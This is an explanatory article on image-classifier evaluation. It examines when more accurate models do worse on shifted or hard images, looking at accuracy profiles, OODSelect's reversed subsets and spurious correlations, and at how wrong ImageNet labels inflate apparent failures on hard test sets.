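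*CNS-Bench* (2025) found similar reversals with shifts that gradually increase in strength, such as a change to a cartoon or painting style. ConvNeXt was more accurate on ID images than DeiT3, a vision transformer with a modern training recipe, but less robust to the shifts. Model rankings also changed with the type and strength of the shift. Larger models tended to be more robust, though *CNS-Bench* attributes part of this to their higher ID accuracy, as the line would predict.

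These reversals can occur despite a strong overall trend because the best models now differ so little on ImageNet. If the log-odds line for ImageNet-V2 still holds above 83%, the accuracy of the best model in the fit, a model that improves from 88% to 90% on ImageNet would be expected to improve from 79.4% to 82.3% on ImageNet-V2. A difference of one or two points in effective robustness could cancel most of that gain. ImageNet accuracy is still a good way to rule out much weaker models, but someone choosing among the best ones should test them on images like those they will have to classify.

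## Can a more accurate model do worse on some images?

A more accurate model can do worse on some images, even correctly labelled photographs. Suppose a new model corrects 500 of its predecessor's errors on a test set but misclassifies 200 images that the predecessor got right. Its average accuracy rises, but anyone whose pictures resemble those 200 would be better off with the old model. Some of these losses are due to chance, since two training runs of the same recipe also differ on many images. To find out whether more accurate models are more likely to fail on an image, evaluators have to test many models of different accuracy on it.

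### Accuracy profiles

Kaplun and colleagues train many networks with the same recipe and test them at successive stages of training. At each stage they record the networks' average accuracy on the whole test set, p, and the share of networks that label one chosen image correctly. The accuracy profile of image z is the curve that connects the two:

A_z(p) = probability that a network with average accuracy p labels image z correctly

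At any average accuracy p, the profiles of all the test images average to p. If one image's profile falls as p increases, the other profiles must, on average, rise faster than p.

An image is "easy" if even weak networks usually get it right, so its profile is close to the line A(p) = 1. One easy OOD example is a shed painted to look like a school bus. An image is "hard" if even the best networks get it wrong, so its profile is close to A(p) = 0. A "compatible" image has a profile close to A(p) = p, so a network with 70% average accuracy has about a 70% chance of getting it right. Compatible images might not have existed, because every image could have had a threshold of average accuracy below which networks always failed on it and above which they always succeeded.

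The profile of a "non-monotone" image falls over some range as average accuracy rises. Kaplun and colleagues show a picture labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a soccer ball. Only the more accurate networks detect the ball, which shifts their predictions away from the label. Weak networks classify another picture, of corn cobs, as a honeycomb. Somewhat better networks rule out honeycomb but are not yet confident that the picture shows corn, so confidence drops as average accuracy rises.

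To decide whether a profile is non-monotone, Kaplun and colleagues add up all its falls:

non-monotonicity score = ∫ max(0, −A′(p)) dp, for p from 0 to 1

If the share of networks that get an image right goes from 20% to 70%, down to 40%, up to 90% and down to 85%, the two drops give a score of 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. They call an image non-monotone if its score is above 0.1, and assign every other image to whichever of the three lines is closest to its profile. The example image would count as non-monotone even though the best networks do far better on it than the worst.

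Random variation can only raise the score, because the score counts only falls in the share of networks that classify an image correctly. For ImageNet, Kaplun and colleagues trained ten networks of each architecture, so if one of the ten changes from right to wrong, the measured share drops by 0.1, which equals the cut-off. For CIFAR-10, they used 50 training runs and smoothed the curves, so those scores should be more reliable.

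ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 contain many compatible images. ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A contain fewer, and are progressively harder. The mix of image types was similar for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

Recht and colleagues used a simple model of skill and difficulty to illustrate why accuracies might fall on a line. It assumes that a more skilled classifier is more likely to classify any given image correctly. Non-monotone images violate this assumption, though the model can still describe averages over a test set fairly well.

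### CIFAR-10-Neg

Kaplun and colleagues then built a test set of non-monotone images, CIFAR-10-Neg, from the test images of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. A wrong label alone can make an image non-monotone, because better networks are more likely to recognise the true class and be marked wrong. To reduce this problem, the researchers kept only images whose labels matched the predictions of a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, used them to score each remaining image for non-monotonicity, and took the 100 highest-scoring images from each class, for a total of 1,000.

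As a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg falls by about 20 points. For ResNet-18 this is partly by design, because the images were selected using ResNet-18 networks. But DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to select them, shows the same fall, so the effect isn't limited to one architecture.

Pretraining removes most of the effect. When Kaplun and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on a small-image version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose along with accuracy on CIFAR-10, and nearly all non-monotonicity on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set disappeared. The profiles of a ResNet-18 without pretraining were more like those of a DenseNet-121 without pretraining than those of a pretrained ResNet-18, so pretraining affected the profiles more than architecture did.

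Fine-tuned CLIP models also improved on CIFAR-10-Neg, but this is weaker evidence because the set contains only images that a fine-tuned CLIP model got right, so that model's accuracy had to end at 100%. The comparison with the other pretrained networks has a different weakness. Those networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with three passes through 5,000 images at a low learning rate, while the ordinary networks had 30 passes through 10,000 images at a higher one. This difference may explain some of the smoothness of the pretrained networks' profiles.

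### Searching for images that reverse the trend

CIFAR-10-Neg is small, and its builders chose its images one at a time. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a search method called OODSelect to study how large a part of a standard OOD test set can reverse the usual relation between ID and OOD accuracy (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*).

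It starts with a large collection of models trained on the same ID data. The evaluator measures each model's accuracy on held-out ID images and runs it on every OOD image. The results form a matrix with one row per model and one column per image, containing 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. A made-up example with three models and six images shows what the search is looking for:

| Model | ID accuracy | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | All six | Images 5 and 6 |
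|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | 0% |

On all six images, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. On images 5 and 6 it falls.

The evaluator fixes the number of images to select, S, and looks for the S images that make the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images as low as possible. Both accuracies are on the probit scale. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so Salaudeen and colleagues give each of the d images a weight s between 0 and 1 instead of simply including or excluding it. A model's accuracy on the selection is then the weighted average of its row in the matrix. They adjust the weights by gradient descent, the method that also trains neural networks, to minimise:

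correlation + λ × (S − s_1 − s_2 − … − s_d)²

The squared term pushes the weights to add up to S, and λ controls how strongly it does so.

With enough images to choose from, a search like this could find a reversal by chance for almost any fixed set of models. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore learn the weights on 60% of the models, use another 20% to choose the best version of the search, and report the correlation on the last 20%, which had no influence on the selection.

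### What the search found

The largest subset on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy comes from chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections to distinguish X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth source. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 X-rays (77%).

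In the full results, the correlation for a selection of that size is −0.46, with a standard error of 0.14. The reversal is much clearer for slightly smaller selections, with a correlation of −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.99 for 30,000. For 60,000 images, the correlation is practically zero.

The wildlife models were trained on pictures from three camera-trap locations and tested on 6,122 pictures from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 on all the test pictures and −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000. In the examples Salaudeen and colleagues show, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones look more like the training data, with a bobcat in the middle of the frame in daylight.

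The table gives the results for all the image sets. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme accuracies can't dominate it. The photographs of everyday objects come from LabelMe, and the sketches come from PACS, which has pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles.

| OOD images | Number | Correlation, all images | Selected images | Share | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
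|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,000 | 16% | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Everyday objects | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
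| Sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that their results don't depend on outlying models. This is right for the X-rays, where the rank correlation reaches −0.99 for 30,000 images. But for hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation is positive on the same selection where the ordinary correlation is negative, so a minority of models probably produced the negative values. The correlation for the sketches is also less than two standard errors from zero, so that subset is little evidence of a reversal.

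### Hard images are not the same as reversing images

To test whether OODSelect simply picks the hardest images, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images that the most models misclassified. They also selected images at random. The table shows the resulting correlations for the X-rays.

| Images selected | OODSelect | Most misclassified | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
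| 7,500 | −0.98 | −0.44 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | −0.97 | −0.07 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

On the most misclassified images, the correlation is usually near zero. Some hard subsets moderately reverse the trend, with correlations of −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 for 500 slides from hospital 5. But for 50,000 X-rays, the two ways of selecting images give strong correlations of opposite sign.

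An image that every model gets wrong can't favour weaker models over stronger ones. The value of exactly zero for the 1,000 most misclassified X-rays probably means that almost no model got any of them right, which leaves no differences between models to correlate. For an image to reverse the ranking, many of the weaker models must get it right. In the example with six images, models A, B and C make three errors in total on images 5 and 6, and three on images 2 and 3. The two pairs are equally hard by error count, but only images 5 and 6 reverse the ranking.

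An evaluator who tests only on a hard subset can therefore miss the images on which the more accurate model does worse. Distance from the training data doesn't identify these images either. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the OOD images whose CLIP representations were least like those of the training images, the correlations were often positive.

### How much accuracy do the better models lose?

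A correlation measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is. Suppose a weak X-ray model is 80% accurate on the selected 55,000 images and 50% accurate on the other 16,433, while a strong model is 78% accurate on the selected images and 80% accurate on the others. The strong model is then about 5 points more accurate on the whole set. If the models in between followed the same pattern exactly, the correlation on the selected images would be close to −1, even though the strong model does only 2 points worse on them than the weak one.

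A large selection can also include many images on which better models do no worse. If we add eight images that all three models get right to images 5 and 6 from the earlier example, the models' accuracy on the ten is 100%, 90% and 80%. Accuracy still falls as ID accuracy rises, but only because of two images. Similarly, better models do worse on average on the 55,000 X-rays, but the number of individual X-rays they are more likely to get wrong could be much smaller.

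Some public accounts of the work overstate the evidence. In *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.46 means that ID accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variation between models on the selected images, which doesn't show that the model with the highest ID accuracy does worst on them. The 6% figure also seems to rest on the doubtful result for sketches.

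### Are spurious correlations the cause?

Salaudeen and colleagues think the more accurate models rely more on spurious cues, such as daylight in the wildlife photographs. This would produce reversed subsets, but other causes could too.

The reversal also appears in the held-out models, so it isn't an accident of the particular models used in the search. But there were no held-out images. Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images because they reverse the trend, so the reversal isn't evidence for any particular explanation of it. A stronger test would be to name the trait that the selected images share, collect new images with that trait, and check whether better models do worse on those too.

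The held-out models also resemble the ones used for selection, since a random split can put a ResNet-50 in one part and a ResNet-152 in the other. When Salaudeen and colleagues kept each architecture family entirely in one part, the effect weakened, though the X-ray result stayed negative. They suggest that different architectures pick up different spurious correlations, but related networks could also share errors unrelated to spurious correlations.

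Finding a trait that the selected images share has proved difficult. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selected images are in the category "Pleural Other", compared with 61% overall. The selected images also differ in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. The share with no finding is almost the same, 39% compared with 38%. These differences are statistically significant, but in a set this large even small differences would be. "Pleural Other" also describes real illness in the lining of the lungs rather than an irrelevant cue. Models may do badly on it because their training data contained few cases or labelled them differently.

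For the other image sets, Salaudeen and colleagues had language and vision models describe how the selected images differ from the training images. They call the results inconsistent: the descriptions for the sketches included "extreme weather conditions", and those for the everyday photographs included "x-ray or radiographic". The procedure compares the selected images with the training data, not with the OOD images left out of the selection, so even a good description might apply to the whole OOD set.

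They also point out that selections of different sizes overlap more than random ones would. This shows that the search keeps finding the same images, but those images may still have nothing recognisable in common.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. In a task with two classes, such as the X-rays, a model is marked correct on a mislabelled image only when it predicts the wrong class, so better models do worse on that image. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their comparison with the most misclassified images separates spurious correlations from general difficulty, including uniform label noise. But a mislabelled image would be among the most misclassified only if nearly all the models recognised its true class. If weak models often failed to, better models would still do worse on the image, but it would not be among the most misclassified.

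For zero-shot vision-language models, however, accuracy on the images selected by OODSelect still rises with ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 for the everyday objects to 1.00 for the tissue slides. This fits the spurious-correlation explanation, because these models did not learn the task from the training sets that contain the misleading cues. It is also some evidence that wrong labels are not the whole explanation, since they should lower the accuracy of any model that recognises the true class. Salaudeen and colleagues are rightly cautious about the result, because the "ID" images may be as unfamiliar to a zero-shot model as the OOD ones, or the model may have seen both during training.

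The preprint states that the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of images. The abstract that Salaudeen and colleagues later published at NeurIPS states that it "can be" one. The evidence supports the later, more cautious wording. It shows that a strong overall trend can coexist with a large subset that reverses it, but not how often spurious correlations are responsible.

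### Reversals on a whole test set

Spurious correlations can make a more accurate model do worse on some images, and evaluators can find such cases without selecting any images. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, trained models on Waterbirds, where the background is a known spurious cue, and recorded ID accuracy and worst-group accuracy after every epoch. The epoch with the best ID accuracy typically did not have the best worst-group accuracy. They found a similar trade-off between training methods.

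They explain how this can happen with a simple linear model, in which some features have the same relation to the target everywhere and others become less reliable after the shift. For example, suppose the target is y = u + e, where u is a reliable feature, e is unpredictable, and each has a variance of 0.5. A model that uses only u has a mean squared error of 0.50 on both ID and OOD data. Now add a second feature, v, which equals y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data. The best ID prediction becomes:

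prediction = u + (2/3) × (v − u)

This lowers the ID error to 0.17. If the noise in v has a standard deviation of 2 in the OOD data, the OOD error rises to 1.83, and the two models rank in opposite orders on the two data sets. If the standard deviation grew only to 0.8, the OOD error would be 0.34, and using v would still help. Using v does harm only when the standard deviation exceeds 1, so a feature can become much less reliable before it makes the model worse.

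In their most detailed experiment, Teney and colleagues used the tumour-detection task from WILDS, in which the test slides come from a new hospital. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes with ten further seeds, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every one of the ten networks, more passes slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

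The differences in ID accuracy were small, so they also trained classifiers in sets of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These covered a much wider range of accuracies. As ID accuracy increased, OOD accuracy first rose and then fell. Nobody would train these classifiers for ordinary use, but they make the pattern in the ordinary models easier to see.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the downward trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with nearly equal ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy.

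The range of models may also explain why Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 on complete sets of tissue slides. Their 944 models included many architectures, some pretrained and some trained from scratch, and a strong correlation across such varied models can hide a flat or reversed trend among the best few.

Teney and colleagues found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five further data sets, two of which contain images (Waterbirds and yearbook portraits from different periods). For the portraits, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. The trade-off can sometimes be avoided. On the tumour task, methods that build in extra knowledge about the problem do better on both ID and OOD data than any model Teney and colleagues tested.

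Work from 2026 finds similar limits for other measures. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies provenance shift, in which the mix of labels from each data source changes, for example when a hospital's data comes mostly from sick patients in training and mostly from healthy ones later. ID worst-group accuracy did not reliably predict OOD worst-group accuracy, which depended closely on the size of the shift. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studies how well methods based on a classifier's outputs or internal features detect OOD images. Detection improved with ID accuracy up to 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50. Above that, further gains in accuracy brought practically no change (rank correlation −0.08).

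Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes work by Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo on whether test sets that show accuracy on the line are suitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. If the model with the best ID accuracy always scores highest on a test set, a method that gives up some ID accuracy to avoid a misleading cue can't rank first. But test sets chosen because they break this trend can't show how common such breaks are in practice.

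Model selection can also hide reversals. Many studies keep only the version of each model with the highest ID accuracy and then measure its OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues point out that this discards versions with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy before anyone has tested them on OOD data. They recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions during development. An evaluator with even a few labelled images from the place where the model will be used could do this simply by saving the model at several stages of training and scoring each version on those images.

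## How much of the failure on hard images comes from wrong labels?

A test counts a classifier as wrong whenever its answer differs from the label, even when the label is wrong. Mislabelled images are therefore concentrated among those with the highest loss. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test images (2%) have wrong labels and that a good classifier confidently recognises the true class on all of them. If it gives the true class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over 999 other classes, the wrong label gets about 0.00001, for a loss of 11.5. Few correctly labelled images have a loss that high, so the 200 will probably all be among the 500 images (5%) with the highest loss and make up 40% of that group.

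Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general relation:

share of wrong labels in a selection = π × c / f

Here π is the share of test images with wrong labels, f is the share of test images selected, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images that are selected. In the example, 0.02 × 1 / 0.05 = 0.40.

Wrong labels can even give a better classifier a worse tail loss. If the classifier above raised its probability for the true class from 0.99 to 0.999 on the 200 mislabeled images, its loss on each would rise by 2.30, and its average loss on the worst 5% would rise by 0.92.

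In practice c is below 1, because classifiers trained on ImageNet also learn some of its labelling mistakes. In Guo's tests, the typical classifier's predictions differed from 53% of the wrong labels.

### Wrong, incomplete and undecidable labels

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ReImageNet, the newest full check of ImageNet's validation set. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that stood out at first viewing and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes. The counts below follow from the paper's results.

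| What the image shows | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet class, matching the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several ImageNet classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One ImageNet class, but not the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several ImageNet classes, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows cover images with wrong labels, which make up about 12% of the set. The labels in the second row are right, but a classifier that names the keyboard in a picture labelled "desk" is still marked wrong.

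These figures depend on who did the checking. The annotators saw suggestions from models, which may have influenced them, and a second round of checks was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published. ReImageNet and an older relabelling, ReaL, agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right. Guo's count puts the share of wrong labels at 11.1% under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL, leaving out images the annotators were unsure about.

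Images that nobody can identify seem to be rare in ImageNet, probably because its builders kept only pictures that people had recognised. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had five trained people label 2,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Only ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, were mislabelled by all five. It is more common for people to recognise what an image shows but be unable to decide which label is correct. A photograph of a shore, for instance, may not show whether the water is a lake or the sea.

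### Expert checks of ImageNet

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ReaL labels. The researchers had six classifiers propose labels for each image. When all the proposals matched the original label, they kept it without review. For the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged whether each proposed class was present. The researchers then dropped the 3,163 images left with no acceptable label. On the remaining images, a classifier that always predicted the original label would score only 90.0%.

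They also found that classifiers learn which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. A picture of a desktop computer, for example, usually contains a monitor, a keyboard and a desk as well. A classifier that chose among the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two strong classifiers of the day matched it 71% of the time. Learning these labeling patterns raises accuracy without improving recognition.

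Shankar and colleagues had three experts, rather than crowd workers, review all 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models made on 40,683 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNet-V2. They then measured multi-label accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if it matches any valid label. For the median model, this was 8.9 points higher than ordinary accuracy.

The five people in the human test first trained on other ImageNet images and wrote a guide to similar classes. They took as long as they liked over each test image. The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent for two models and three of the people. "Objects" covers the 590 classes that are not living things.

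| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet, objects | ImageNet-V2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On objects, even the least accurate person beat the best model. Each of the five people's accuracy differed by no more than a point between the two sets, while the models lost 5 to 8 points on ImageNet-V2. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that images with several valid labels may cause the drop on ImageNet-V2. They probably cause some of it, since most models lost 11 to 14 points of ordinary accuracy, but a sizeable drop remains after the models get credit for every valid label. Engstrom and colleagues found that the new images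 are somewhat less typical of their classes, which evidently doesn't make them much harder for trained people. However, all five people co-wrote the study, and three of them had reviewed the same images more than six months earlier.

Models have since caught up. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) studied ViT-3B, a large vision transformer with 89.5% ordinary accuracy. On the 20,000 ImageNet images that Shankar's group had annotated, its multi-label accuracy was 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them all and discussed any new prediction on which they disagreed. They judged that in 298 cases the model was right, the answer was unclear or the label was faulty. Of the 378 real mistakes, about 41% were "major", meaning obvious to anyone who knows the classes, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

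The model's error rate was about 10.5% on the original labels, 3.7% with multi-label scoring and 2.1% after the review, and obvious mistakes came to less than 1%. These figures somewhat understate the model's errors. The panel looked only at images the model had apparently got wrong, so the review could only lower the error rate and would have missed any case where the model reproduced a wrong label.

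Vasudevan and colleagues then tested a more accurate model. It corrected 209 of ViT-3B's mistakes and seemed to make 170 new ones, but on review, nearly half of those 170 predictions were right or involved a faulty label. On a subset of 1,000 images, the new model scored 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for the best person from 2020. The person did slightly better on objects, at 99.0% against 98.8%.

### How many of the hardest images are mislabelled?

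Guo used ReImageNet to count wrong labels among images that different sets of classifiers misclassify. Two of the rules below imitate the filters used to build ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-D, a set of computer-generated images.

| Images selected | Share of validation set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Four models are all wrong (ImageNet-D's rule) | 10.8% | 41% |
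| 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet are all wrong | 3.8% | 61% |
| CLIP is wrong on all 324 crops (ImageNet-Hard's rule) | 3.3% | 54% |

The share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time the selection halves in size, except in selections based on many crops. It matters little whether the evaluator tightens the filter by adding models or by showing each model more views of the image. Of the 3.8% of images whose labels received the lowest average probability from the 66 classifiers, 58% were wrongly labeled. Selecting the hardest images by loss therefore gives about the same share of wrong labels as selecting them by counting errors.

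Among the images that all 66 classifiers misclassified, another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single labelled object, which is the kind of image a builder of a hard test set wants. Meding and colleagues attributed only a small part of their "impossible" images to wrong labels, but 41% of the labels are wrong in a selection of about the same size in the table, so their estimate was probably too low.

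Wrong labels can be just as concentrated among hard images in datasets where they are rare overall. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels differ from most people's answer, but about half of the 13 to 36 images left by the strictest filters in Guo's tests had wrong labels. On ImageNet-V2, all 66 classifiers missed the same 726 images. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 67% of these had wrong labels, based on human relabelling.

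Picking images by hand can prevent much of this. Guo had one person label samples of the published sets without seeing any model's predictions. For ImageNet-A, whose builders picked clear images by hand after filtering, 10% of the labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself. This figure is rough because the person couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 images. For ImageNet-Hard, combining these labels with ReImageNet's gives a label error rate of about 36%, well above the 14.7% its builders estimated.

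Volkov and colleagues estimate a minimum number of wrong labels by counting images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, agree with each other but not with the label. They correct for shared mistakes by subtracting the rate at which the two models are jointly wrong on relabelled ImageNet images. This gives at least 433 wrong labels in ImageNet-A (5.8%) and 2,861 in ImageNet-Sketch (5.6%). The method assumes that the two models share mistakes no more often on these sets than on ImageNet, which is doubtful for ImageNet-A because its photographs were chosen to fool networks.

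### Would correct labels turn failures into successes?

Models often get mislabeled images wrong even when scored against the corrected label. On the 2,763 single-class images with a wrong original label, the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested gave the corrected label only 36% to 46% of the time. EVA-02, the best of the ten overall, scored 96.9% where the original label was right and 35.6% where it was wrong. Some of its failures come from reproducing the original label, but the mislabeled images are also difficult, and the features that confuse annotators can confuse models too. For example, a picture may show one of two nearly identical species of snake.

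Guo rescored the part of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators found in the picture. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change that could be due to chance. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors and lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where the original label named something that wasn't in the picture. Models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The size of the correction depends heavily on the scoring rule. When the original labels were also accepted, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.

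Some images are hard even when their labels are correct. Each of 5,735 validation images was missed by at least 50 of the 66 classifiers. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on these images, and 48% of their errors were on images with wrong labels. According to both ReaL and ReImageNet, 444 of the 5,735 images show only the labelled class. The same 36 models scored 44% on those 444, which is twice as high but still very low for models of this kind.

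A small human test supports the same conclusion. Recht and colleagues took the 5% of CIFAR-10 test images that the fewest models classified correctly, 500 from the original set and 115 from their replication, and asked nine graduate students to label them. The students averaged 77% on the original images and 78% on the new ones. People averaged 93.9% on the whole original test set in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), so images that are hard for models are harder for people too. Wrong labels could account for much of this gap on the original images, since the test set has about 80 of them and all might be among the 500. Wrong labels are less likely to explain the gap on the new images, because Recht and colleagues had checked those labels and found no errors even among the images that every model missed.

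### When noisy labels reverse the trend

Wrong test labels can make better models look worse. Suppose that a fraction q of the labels in a two-class subset are wrong and that a model recognises the true class with probability a on every image. Its measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − q) + (1 − a) × q = q + a × (1 − 2q)

If q is above one half, measured accuracy falls as a rises. Few test sets have a q that high overall, but someone searching for images that reverse the trend could collect a subset that does.

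Sanyal and colleagues study how wrong training labels can make a model do worse on shifted images, even when every test label is right. If a training image of a cat is labelled "dog", nothing about the cat explains the label, so a network that trains until it fits every label has to memorise this one from irrelevant details, such as a patch of carpet. These details do little harm on ID images, but a shift that changes them can alter many predictions. More training data helps the network learn the useful features, which raises ID accuracy, but it also adds more wrong labels to memorise.

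They prove a version of this for linear classifiers with two classes. The shift changes only irrelevant features, and the classifier gives weight to n of them. The sizes of those weights lie between τ and M. On average the shift pushes against the weights by at least γ per unit of weight, with random variation σ in each feature, and C is the highest score the classifier gives to any image in the class. If C is less than n × τ × γ, the chance that the shift changes a correct prediction in that class is at least:

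1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = n × (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, if every weight is 0.1, γ is 0.25, σ is 0.5 and C is 1, the shift changes at least 22% of the predictions when there are 50 irrelevant features and at least 99% when there are 100.

The proof requires a shift that moves features against the classifier's weights. Sanyal and colleagues created such a shift in their simulations by moving each irrelevant feature in the direction that hurt the trained classifier. A shift unrelated to the classifier would move some features in a helpful direction and others in a harmful one, so much of the effect would cancel out.

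In their tests on real images, where the shift was not chosen this way, they trained more than 400 networks on satellite photographs in five classes. Region was spuriously correlated with label in 90% of the training images, and label noise was applied with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy when the labels were clean, and rose less strongly when the networks stopped short of fitting all the noisy labels. With noisy labels but no spurious correlation, the two accuracies were almost unrelated. The reversal in this setting therefore required noisy labels, networks that fitted all of them, and a spurious correlation, and the noise was far heavier than in ImageNet. The same combination could cause reversed trends elsewhere, but an evaluator would need to check for all three conditions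 before drawing that conclusion.

### What it costs to remove label errors

The most reliable remedy is for people to review the images with the highest loss. Shankar's group spent a median of 26 seconds on each image. At that rate, one person could review the worst 5% of ImageNet's validation set in about 18 hours. Hard images take longer, and one reviewer isn't enough, since the person who labelled Guo's samples missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels. Reviewing only one model's worst images would also favour that model, because only its apparent errors would be checked for wrong labels. A fairer review covers every compared model's worst images, plus a random sample, and hides which model made which prediction.

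Models can do some of the label review. In an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the difficult cases where it disagreed with them. But models are least reliable on the images where evaluators most need help. Guo counted a label as wrong only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both rejected it. With this rule, the models caught 68% of the wrong labels among filtered ImageNet images, but only one of the 14 that the human annotator had found in the ImageNet-A sample.

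Multi-label scoring handles images of several objects, and an evaluator can extend it to cross-entropy by adding up the probabilities of all the valid classes before taking the logarithm. If an image shows a desk and a monitor and a classifier gives each a probability of 0.45, its loss is 0.11 instead of 0.80. Reviewers first have to find all the valid labels, and the list is never quite complete because each new model may name something they overlooked. The scoring is also lenient, because a model can pass by naming a minor object in the background. Volkov and colleagues address this by also testing models on crops that contain exactly one annotated object. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on these crops, although removing the surroundings probably caused part of the drop.

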